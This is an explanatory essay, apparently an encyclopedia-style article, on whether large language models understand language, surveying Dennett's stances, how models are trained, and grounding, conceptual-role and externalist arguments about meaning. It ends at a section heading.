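# Do large language models understand what they say? The design stance, the intentional stance and the source of meaning

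## What are the design stance and the intentional stance, and what does a language model do?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, usually train it further to act as an assistant, and sell the result in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these products questions in ordinary language, and the answers are often good. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how to describe this. Some hold that a model has only statistical knowledge of how words go together, and that its readers supply the meaning. Others hold that some models understand part of what they write, or have beliefs and goals in a modest sense.

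The suspicion that readers supply most of the meaning in a program's output is older than large language models. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, recall that people held very personal conversations with it and asked its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they typed. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understood them. Today's models can do vastly more, so ELIZA doesn't show whether they understand, but it is a good reason not to treat a user's sense of being understood as evidence that they do.

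Much of the disagreement is about which kind of explanation suits a language model. The usual terms for these kinds of explanation come from a paper about chess.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. The following example is adapted from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose the computer could capture your knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. Will it take the knight?

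You would predict the machine's move from the physical stance by using its physical make-up and the laws of physics to trace the electricity through its circuits. This assumes nothing about chess or programming and always works in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. People use the physical stance mostly when something has broken, because a chess manual doesn't help predict what a flooded computer will do.

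From the design stance, you predict what a system will do from what its makers built it to do, assuming that it works as designed. If you have the program, you can follow its instructions and calculate the reply, whatever the chips are made of. You do the same with less effort when you glance at an alarm clock and conclude that it will ring at seven, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The description can be coarse or fine. An engineer may treat the chess computer as transistors and switches, or as larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, and in either case assumes that each part does its job. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions. Some systems are also too complex to predict this way, and Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers already were, even for their own designers.

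That leaves the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions "attitudes".) You ask what the computer ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. You then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Here, you assume that it knows where the pieces are and wants to win. Taking the knight would lose the rook, so you predict that it will leave the knight alone.

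This prediction assumes that the machine works as designed, as the design stance does, and also that the design is good. Suppose the program looks only two moves ahead and the rook is lost on the fourth. The computer then takes the knight. It hasn't malfunctioned, and someone who knew how far the program searches would have predicted the move. The intentional stance also fails if you misjudge the computer's information or goals, if several moves are equally good, or if you are too weak a player to find the best one. Dennett called such predictions precarious, but he defended making them because they came true often enough to be useful and an opponent had no other workable method at the time.

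In Dennett's account, people can take all three stances toward the same computer without contradicting one another. An opponent adopts the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program adopts the design stance, and a repairman adopts the physical stance. In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs should help with prediction, and he was happy for people to call them "Intentional whatnots" instead. Ten years later he went further and held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. That is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them.

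Recent writing on AI often misses the change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implications, and says that independent support is needed to conclude that a model has real intentionality. This fits the 1971 paper well enough, but not *True Believers*, in which only the strategy's success could confirm that a belief exists.

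### What a language model computes

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then adjusts the list layer by layer, using the other tokens available to it. The list for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then stop reflecting the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

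At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit as the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of those results. The example below uses the prompt "The milk is boiling over, so turn off the" and an imaginary vocabulary of only four tokens. The scores are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

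| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Loss if the text really continues this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| gas | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.42 |
| light | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 2.42 |
| piano | −2 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 4.42 |

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate step picks a token from it. Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems sample, which means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. "Heat" comes up about two times in three, and "piano" about once in eighty. Dividing the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, as the fourth column shows. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the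 end.

Any single answer is therefore one sample from many possible answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with a single sample from it. A model can answer a question one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday with no change in the network, so anyone who wants to credit it with a belief has to decide whether the belief is in the sampled answer or in the probabilities.

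The scores depend on the network's weights, of which there are billions, and no programmer sets those by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over real text and checks, at every position, how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The measure of error, or loss, for a stretch of text with *T* predictions is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

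where p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the true next token, given all the true tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the network had given every true token a probability of 1. It is large when the network gave the true token almost none, as the last column of the table shows for a text in which someone does turn off the piano. After each batch of text the algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains its own right answers.

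A model must learn more than grammar to lower this number. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that it could learn arithmetic from completing "The square root of 4 is" and literary history from naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*. From "The professor said that he", it may also learn a prejudice, associating professors with men. All three improve its predictions, and the formula treats them alike.

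A network that has only been pretrained continues texts. It may respond to a question with more questions, if a page like that would probably continue that way. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good responses, using the same kind of loss. They then collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. As Lin stresses, these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the assistant is not a removable filter on top of a neutral core. After this training, a probability of 0.66 for "heat" partly reflects what the raters liked, and is no longer an estimate of how a text from the web would continue.

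### What developers have added

Much of the sceptical literature dates from around 2020, when the models it discussed handled only text. Many current models also accept images, audio or video, which the system converts into tokens, and can use tools. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that wraps around it. If the model produces text in the form of a command, say to search the web or run a program, the harness carries out the command and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop can repeat many times without a person stepping in.

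Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. "Reasoning" models are now trained to produce many intermediate tokens before they answer. In mathematics, the reward can depend on whether a proof is valid, which has little to do with whether it resembles anything in the training text. Keller and Eisenmann cite AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning and reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Language models reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

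Lin counts "just next-token prediction" among the misconceptions for similar reasons. The phrase describes each step of the calculation correctly, but it leaves out the loop, in which a system can act as a controller that makes decisions, and every stage of training after the first. None of this proves that a model understands anything, since an image also reaches the network as numbers, and a harness is only code. But the premises "these systems have only ever seen text" and "they have only ever learned to imitate it" are now false of the leading systems, so anyone who argues from either one needs to restate the argument.

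### Whose design?

Explaining a language model by its design requires knowing what counts as its design. This is easy with ordinary software. The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that programmers normally understand a program in terms of what they designed it to execute. But nobody designed the rule that puts "heat" ahead of "piano" in a language model.

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that the phrase "design stance" covers two different strategies. One is to predict a thing's behaviour from what its designer meant it to do. This relies on the intentional stance, because it treats the designer as a rational agent. The other is to assign functions to the thing and its parts by asking what they would be good for, without considering designers. The paper's example is a set of Babylonian vessels containing iron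 and copper. Judged by what they would be good for, the vessels are batteries, but their makers may equally have meant them to hold sacred scrolls, believing that the metals warded off divine terror. Vermaas and colleagues find both strategies in Dennett, who insists that an old iron can be a doorstop whatever its maker intended, yet keeps writing about Mother Nature as a designer.

The design stance partly suits a system that comes out of training, because the developers' intentions help predict what it will do. They meant to make a helpful assistant, so if you ask for a summary, you can expect one. But they had no intentions about individual weights, and training can produce behavior they did not want. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, training makes confident answers more probable, whatever the developers intended.

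A better fit, I think most readers of Dennett would agree, is to let training play the part that natural selection plays in biology.

Natural selection has no intentions, but it preserves what works. Dennett argued that this alone would entitle a visitor to another planet to expect the creatures there to respond sensibly to common events. Training likewise preserves whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward. On this reading, the function of a part of the network is whatever it does that led training to preserve it, and someone predicting the model's behavior should consider what training rewarded before considering what the company hoped for.

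But the basic description of the design then becomes nearly empty. "Training shaped it to predict the next token" is about as informative as "evolution shaped it to leave offspring", which is true of both oysters and owls. Keller and Eisenmann object on similar grounds to the argument that a model with such a simple objective cannot have any real cognition. They argue that a simple objective puts few limits on the machinery that ends up serving it. Detailed predictions from the design stance require an account of what the network's parts do, which only experiments on its internals can provide.

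Treating training as the designer also makes the two stances less opposed. Vermaas and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan that if an organism had come to behave rationally by accident, it would be foolish to expect it to continue doing so. Something in its history has to support the expectation. For a language model the obvious candidate is training, so anyone who treats a model as a rational agent needs some explanation of why training would have made it behave like one.

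### Meaning, understanding and agency

Suppose a screen in a kitchen displays the model's output, "The milk is boiling over, so turn off the heat." People ask at least three different questions about a case like this, often at the same time.

One question is whether the words in the output mean anything. Does "the milk" refer to some actual milk, and is the sentence an instruction before anyone reads it? A "yes" would not imply much about the machine, since a printed warning on a stove has meaning even though the sticker understands nothing.

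Whether the model understands its output is a question about the model itself, and storing the right information may not be enough. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates carrying information about the world from having a belief about it. Dennett made a similar point with a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik possesses the information in a sense, but he cannot use it to decide anything, whereas the chess computer uses its information to choose a move. Understanding may also come in degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of it, so it may be wrong to ask for a plain yes or no.

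Whether the model wants the heat off is a question about agency. An agent in this sense has attitudes of its own that explain what it does. Engineers use the word more broadly. For van Duijn and colleagues, agents perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. A model whose harness controls the stove could meet that definition even if it remains unsettled whether the model has desires. Lin therefore distinguishes competence at a task from agency, and advises against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

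The answers can differ. The sticker has meaning but understands nothing. Dennett's chess computer has goals, at least by his standard, but has never produced a sentence. Enthusiasts tend to assume that a model that gives a good answer understands, and that a model that understands also wants things. Sceptics sometimes conclude that a model's words mean nothing because it intends nothing. That conclusion needs the further premise that words have meaning only if someone produced them with a communicative intention, that is, to get something across to an audience. The premise may be true, but it needs an argument.

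### Reading knowledge

A sceptic can grant that a language model has reading knowledge, which is knowledge of a language or subject gained only from texts and not from dealing with the things they describe. This is a more modest position than claiming that the model is ELIZA on a larger scale. Someone who had read every book on sailing but never been on a boat could pass a written exam, find mistakes in a manual and give sound advice about knots. Many sailors would still say that there is something about sailing she does not understand. The sceptic says that, in the same way, there is something about boiling milk that a model does not understand, and can add that the model is worse off than the reader, who has at least felt wind and got wet. This position explains the model's good answers without conceding that it understands.

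Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from reading. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that children must learn some 7 to 10 words a day to reach an adult vocabulary by the age of 20, and cite research suggesting that they learn most of these by reading. But children already know a good deal about the world when they start to read, and *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) treats this as decisive. It argues that understanding the world must come before understanding language, which is why people cannot learn a language just by listening to the radio, and why a model that only reads during training cannot come to understand language.

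The claim that models only read was fair for early models, but it poorly describes a model that has trained on images, or on programs that it wrote and ran. When such a model runs its own code and gets an error message, it is dealing directly with the program that its words are about. It has had no comparable contact with milk, so "reading knowledge" may be the right name for what a model has on some subjects but not on others.

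## Can the meaning of words be learned from text alone?

Training only on text exposes a model to the word "milk" many times but never to milk itself. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on such systems, in which about half of the respondents agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The best-known arguments against this view are thought experiments.

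### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of characters. He follows the rules, which are based only on the characters' shapes, to put together other strings and pass them back. The people outside read the strings as questions and answers, and they can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. But following the rules doesn't make Searle understand Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

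Many critics reply that the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by letting the man memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head. The man now contains the whole system, and he still couldn't tell you which character means "milk". Defenders of the reply don't find this decisive. Someone who memorised a chess computer's program and worked through it by hand might win games without seeing why any move was good, and arguably the knowledge of chess would belong to the program.

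One argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone is that training rewards a language model only for predicting forms, so form is all the model can have. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that this doesn't follow without a general premise about symbols, in Paul and Patricia Churchland's formulation: syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. Søgaard adds that this premise is an empirical claim and may be false. The premise is also too general to show much about text in particular. If Searle is right, a program connected to cameras understands nothing either, because the images reach it as more symbols.

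Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is more specific. Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them, which is a different question from whether the machine understands. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of shapes it looks up leads only to more strings, so the search never ends. The premise is that relations among symbols, however many, never amount to a relation between a symbol and a thing.

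Harnad had in mind programs that work on hand-coded symbols. A typical example is SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks around on command, in which "block" referred to blocks because the programmer had arranged it. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying symbols to representations derived from the senses, and he expected neural networks to help. A dictionary is also a poor stand-in for a modern training set, which contains not only definitions of "milk" but also people's complaints that the milk has gone off. If Harnad's premise is true, though, the complaints don't help, since they are only more symbols.

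In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument directly about language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes excellent at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

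Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions that people use them to express. The octopus in their thought experiment gets only the expressions. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody could work out the intentions from the expressions alone, an attempt they call "hopeless". From this premise they predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away, for instance when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult.

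The prediction has done badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind, and they changed the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. In that version, the octopus's behaviour gives no evidence that it lacks understanding, and only the intuition that its messages mean nothing to it remains. The definition of meaning is also open to question. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, philosophers distinguish the standing meaning of a sentence in a language from what a speaker intends by it on an occasion. Someone who asks "Is the milk still on the stove?" may intend you to take it off. A learner could miss that intention and still know what the sentence means in English. Bender and Koller recognise the distinction, but the absence of intentions from the text is a more direct objection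 to learning what speakers intend than to learning the standing meaning of sentences.

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, reaches a sceptical conclusion without a thought experiment. For a system to understand, Titus argues, the meanings of its internal states must help to explain why it behaves as it does. Where people put their words correlates strongly with what they mean, so a system that tracked only the placement of words would still produce text that looks meaningful. Titus thinks this better explains what language models do. Experiments could overturn this claim, unlike Searle's premise. Titus calls experiments on the causes inside a network a promising way to test it, but finds the evidence from one such study weak.

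### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Harnad's argument and the octopus story both rest on the premise that a word must be connected to things in the world to mean anything. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny this. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a "perpetual motion machine" can't exist. You can understand "aphid-sized accordion", although presumably nobody has made one. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both phrases for a long time before they knew that.

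Their best example is the postage stamp, which seems as concrete as a thing can be. A country could make its stamps out of glass, make them bigger than a house, or sell stamps that exist only online. You have never considered all these possible stamps, so a list of them can't fix your concept of a stamp. The cases share a role, in that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards came in, nobody had to relearn the word "stamp" to know that you could buy one with a card. Conceptual role theory is the general view that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.

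If conceptual role theory is right, text is a good place to look for meaning, because people use their concepts when they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery are related has part of the concept of a stamp. The octopus likewise has part of the concept of a coconut, even though it doesn't know what coconuts look like, just as "water" had meaning before people knew that water was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and absent for others, and they expect that seeing and acting would make a model's concepts richer.

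Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, collect the standard objections to this theory. If meaning depends on the whole web of relations among words, changing any one relation could change every meaning, and two people who disagree about credit cards would not quite mean the same thing by "stamp". It is also hard to explain how relations among words determine when "the milk is boiling" would be true. Ned Block, who did much to develop the theory, was unsure whether a word's role is its meaning or only helps to determine it.

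Block's version of the theory also included perception and action in a word's role. The role of "milk" then includes seeing it rise in the pan and reaching for the knob, and a model trained only on text lacks that part. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the strong claim that a text-only model means what we mean, though it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the model has part of a concept. Millière and Buckner put more weight on a different objection. A model learns which words tend to go together, and it isn't clear that such correlations amount to inferential relations, such as the one from "she bought a stamp" to "she paid for something". There are some theorems on this point.

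### What assertions give away

Bender and Koller had also asked whether a system could learn what programs do by reading code that it never runs. Code contains some clues, because programmers write tests. If a programmer sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3, they expect the test to pass, so the two lines together are evidence of what the equals sign does. Ordinary language contains similar evidence, because people tend to write what they believe.

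In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. The learner may ask only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It chooses its questions, but it must stop after a finite number and turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure, which can't ask any questions, then uses two of these representations to decide whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If the procedure is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language.

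In a language where every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, such as plain arithmetic, the learner can always succeed by brute force. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and records the position of the first match. "2+2", "3+1" and "4" all lead to the same position, so the separate procedure only has to compare positions.

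The method fails when values depend on context, and Merrill and colleagues prove that for some languages no method would work. Suppose a family of programs shares a hidden number M, which may be infinite. One program prints whether some number n is less than M, and another always prints "True". The learner checks whether the two outputs are equal for values of n up to 1,000, and they are every time. That fits an infinite M, but it also fits an M of 1,001, in which case the outputs differ for every larger n. Wherever the learner stops, a finite M just above the largest n it tried would have given the same answers.

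This is a real impossibility result, but it is easy to overinterpret. The learner fails because no finite number of observations rules out every hidden number, and it would still fail if it could run the programs for n up to 1,000. The result therefore seems to depend as much on the limits of finite evidence as on the limits of text. The standard is also strict, since one mistake in any context counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues add in a footnote that if n has a ceiling, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a ceiling of one million. However, their learner can choose what to ask, while a language model is limited to what people happened to write. They don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect it to be harder than code.

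### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) showed that this relation, which seems clearly to depend on meaning, is reflected in how often sentences occur together.

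They had to assume something about the people who write the text. Their speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, choose sentences that give the listener information and keep the cost of speaking low. The listener takes in everything the first time, so repeating a point conveys nothing. Suppose now that a speaker has said "I have two cats". Adding "I have a cat" is useless, and exactly as useless as saying "I have a cat" twice in a row. That comparison gives the test. For sentences x and y,

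x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x$) is the probability that it consists of x and then ends. Dividing by the probability of ending cancels out how common the first sentence is, and comparing with p(yy) allows for the fact that some sentences are longer or more awkward than others.

The table shows the calculation in both directions, using invented probabilities. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio for the pair minus the natural logarithm of the ratio for repeating the second sentence, so a score of zero indicates entailment.

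| Pair | Probability of adding the second sentence | Probability of ending after the first | Ratio | Ratio for repeating the second sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats." "I have a cat." | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.003 / 0.3 = 0.01 | 0 |
| "I have a cat." "I have two cats." | 0.012 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01 | 1.39 |

The calculation involves neither cats nor truth, so someone who knew only the probabilities could work out which sentence entails which. However, the "if and only if" was slightly too strong. Merrill and colleagues noted in a later erratum that the score can also be zero when two sentences nearly contradict each other, so a zero is good evidence of entailment only if such a near-contradiction is unlikely.

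The proof assumes a model whose probabilities are exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing pairs of four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the number in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, which should help. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability of the same sentence twice in a row, and people write this so rarely that training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate. In a toy language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, even a very simple model that looked at three utterances at a time separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance.

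Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using English sentence pairs that people had labelled. On the general collections of pairs, the score distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text tended to do better. But entailed pairs had higher scores than non-entailed pairs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. After reading one sentence, the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence it entailed than the theory allows.

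The explanation may be that people are more repetitive than Grice's ideal speakers. The researchers took runs of six sentences from several sources and counted how often the first five entailed the sixth. This happened in about 0.2% of cases in Wikipedia and 1.9% in one collection of news articles. Speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000. Some writers repeat a point for emphasis. One reviewer, for example, complained about the lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others give their reasons and then state a conclusion that those reasons already entail.

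The 2024 result supports the idea that probabilities contain information about entailment, but counts against the theory that predicted it. Because the test works in the opposite direction from the one predicted, it is also weaker evidence that the models track entailment itself. An entailed sentence usually stays on the subject of the one before, and that alone might make it more likely. For sentences built with "and" and "or", however, the predicted direction did work better, which a preference for staying on the subject doesn't obviously explain.

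Even a perfect version of the test would recover only relations between sentences. That would suit conceptual role theory very well, but Harnad could reply that it is only a more detailed version of his merry-go-round, in which symbols lead only to other symbols.

### Colour, direction and touch

A word like "red" is harder to learn from text because its meaning seems to depend mainly on experience. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the distances between text-trained models' internal representations of colour words with the distances between the colours as people see them. The two patterns corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. People evidently write about orange in ways that reflect its similarity to red.

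A model could learn how colour words relate to one another without learning which colours they refer to. Similarly, you can draw a map of a set of towns from the distances between them, but you can't tell which way is north. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples would be enough for a model to make the connection. They gave models prompts that matched some words to positions in a small grid or to numerical colour codes, then asked about words not in the examples. The small models struggled, but GPT-3 could often answer correctly. Piantadosi and Hill interpret this to mean that the model already had the right relations and needed only a little help to line them up with the world.

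Some patterns can be matched without examples. Søgaard points to programs that produce a bilingual dictionary by matching the layout of word representations in one language to the layout in another, with no translated pairs to start from. This bears on an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928, that a structure of relations alone fits too many things to pick out any of them. Søgaard answers that distances in a model's representation space are fixed and many of its relations have a recognisable interpretation, so far fewer things fit the structure. But the programs match one set of representations to another. Søgaard calls what this achieves "weak" referential semantics, and reserves the strong kind for a relation to the world itself.

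In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu and colleagues compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words on the same scales. The human ratings came from two existing datasets, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Participants had judged such things as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how far they experience it by sight or touch, and how far it involves the hands or the mouth. The models' ratings matched people's best on properties that have little to do with the body, less well on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on the visual scales.

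A rating is also text, so this shows only which human judgements a model can reproduce. The ranking is still informative, because if text contained everything about a concept, the models should have had no special trouble with ratings involving hands and mouths. Perhaps people write less about how to hold a flower than about whether flowers are pleasant because their readers already know how to use their hands.

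### The vector grounding problem

A language model works on long lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than on symbols like SHRDLU's. These vectors are not arbitrary labels, since words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Harnad hoped that neural networks would help with grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that switching to vectors doesn't help by itself, because a vector needs a connection to milk to mean milk, just as a symbol does. They call this the vector grounding problem.

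They think much of the debate has gone astray because people use "grounding" for five different things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds and movements.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words or concepts.
- Communicative grounding is what two people do when they make sure they mean the same thing.
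- Epistemic grounding connects a word to facts in a store of information.

They think only referential grounding would solve the problem. Harnad's sensorimotor solution links one representation inside the system to another, which leaves open how the sensory representation comes to be about anything. If it is about an object because it resembles that object, we still need to explain how resemblance grounds it.

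Their own answer draws on theories that say an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. For example, flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. Natural selection preserved that state because it helped frogs catch flies, so it represents flies, and it misrepresents what is there when a bee triggers it. A language model's states can carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. But pretraining selects states for predicting words, which seems to be a function concerned with language rather than the world.

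Later training changes this, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Training a model on people's preferences between answers favours true answers over false ones. Suppose a rater prefers the answer that milk boils at about 100 °C to the answer that it boils at 60 °C. Training then strengthens whatever states in the model led to the right answer, and it does so because of a fact about milk. Those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, even though the model has still handled only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not arguing that models understand language or have minds.

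*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether a model might do just as well without this kind of grounding, in which case the model's success would be no reason to think it has any. Søgaard objects to the role this account gives to history. If a pretrained model were so good that later training left all its weights unchanged, the models before and after would be identical, yet on this account only one of them would refer to anything. The same would be true of their copies. Søgaard finds this absurd. It may be less absurd than it looks, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless because of where it came from. But people confer value on banknotes, so the comparison gives only limited support to an account of meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters.

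There is a more practical difficulty. Raters reward what they believe, or what sounds right to them, and they rarely go and boil some milk. The argument works best where the reward really depends on how things are. (Other philosophers look for reference in a model's link to the community whose words it learned, which wouldn't depend on rewards at all.)

### What images and checked tasks change

How much training on images matters depends on which argument one accepts. Searle's argument is unaffected. Harnad called for a connection to the senses, so a model that can pick out milk in photographs partly meets his requirement. For Piantadosi and Hill, images enrich concepts the model already partly had, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that models trained on images gave better visual ratings.

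Titus extends the objection about word placement to systems trained on images. Some of these systems learn by judging whether a caption belongs with a picture, so they too may be tracking which items occur together, with pictures now among the items. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree, since they hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model could learn from captioned pictures without acquiring any states whose function is to represent the world, and a text-only model could acquire such states from the right kind of feedback.

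Training on tasks that a computer can check bears on different premises. Bender and Koller's learner was given code without its output. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets a reward if it works learns from the result, so it doesn't have to infer from other people's tests what an equals sign does. The reward also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. If selection for getting things right grounds a representation, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, then a language model's representations of what programs do should be among its best grounded.

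That reasoning applies to programs and proofs, which a computer can check on its own, but not to milk. The case would be different if a model controlled a real stove and was rewarded only when a thermometer showed that the pan had stayed below boiling. Titus might still ask whether the model was tracking the milk or only the thermometer readings, but one could ask the same about a cook who relies on a thermometer.

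## Can a model's words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text?

The arguments about grounding concern what a model can learn about milk from text. Semantic externalists, however, think a speaker can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it, because other people have already connected the word with the thing. If they are right, a model might refer to milk by relying on that connection, as people often do.

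### Names and their histories

People today can talk about Shakespeare even though they never met him and may believe false things about him. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of uses. Someone gave a baby a name, and other people picked it up and passed it on until it reached us. The name refers to the person who was first given it, whatever the speaker believes. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb therefore has a false belief about Einstein rather than a true belief about whoever did invent it.

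Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1975 about words for natural kinds, such as "water". He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. Semantic externalism is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on facts like these, outside the speaker's head.

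In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models. The octopus argument assumes that a model receives only forms. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms have histories, since people wrote "Peano" in the training text to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and sends it to a friend. Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved that, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence, their trail would not be about anyone.

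Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously suggest that a model's output is like Luke's message rather than the trail. Their answer depends on whether a model belongs to the community whose uses of "Peano" lead back to Peano, and they leave that open. Luke belongs to it without doing anything special. A model has learned from the community's texts and exchanges messages with its members, but nobody has yet said what else membership requires.

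### Joining the chain

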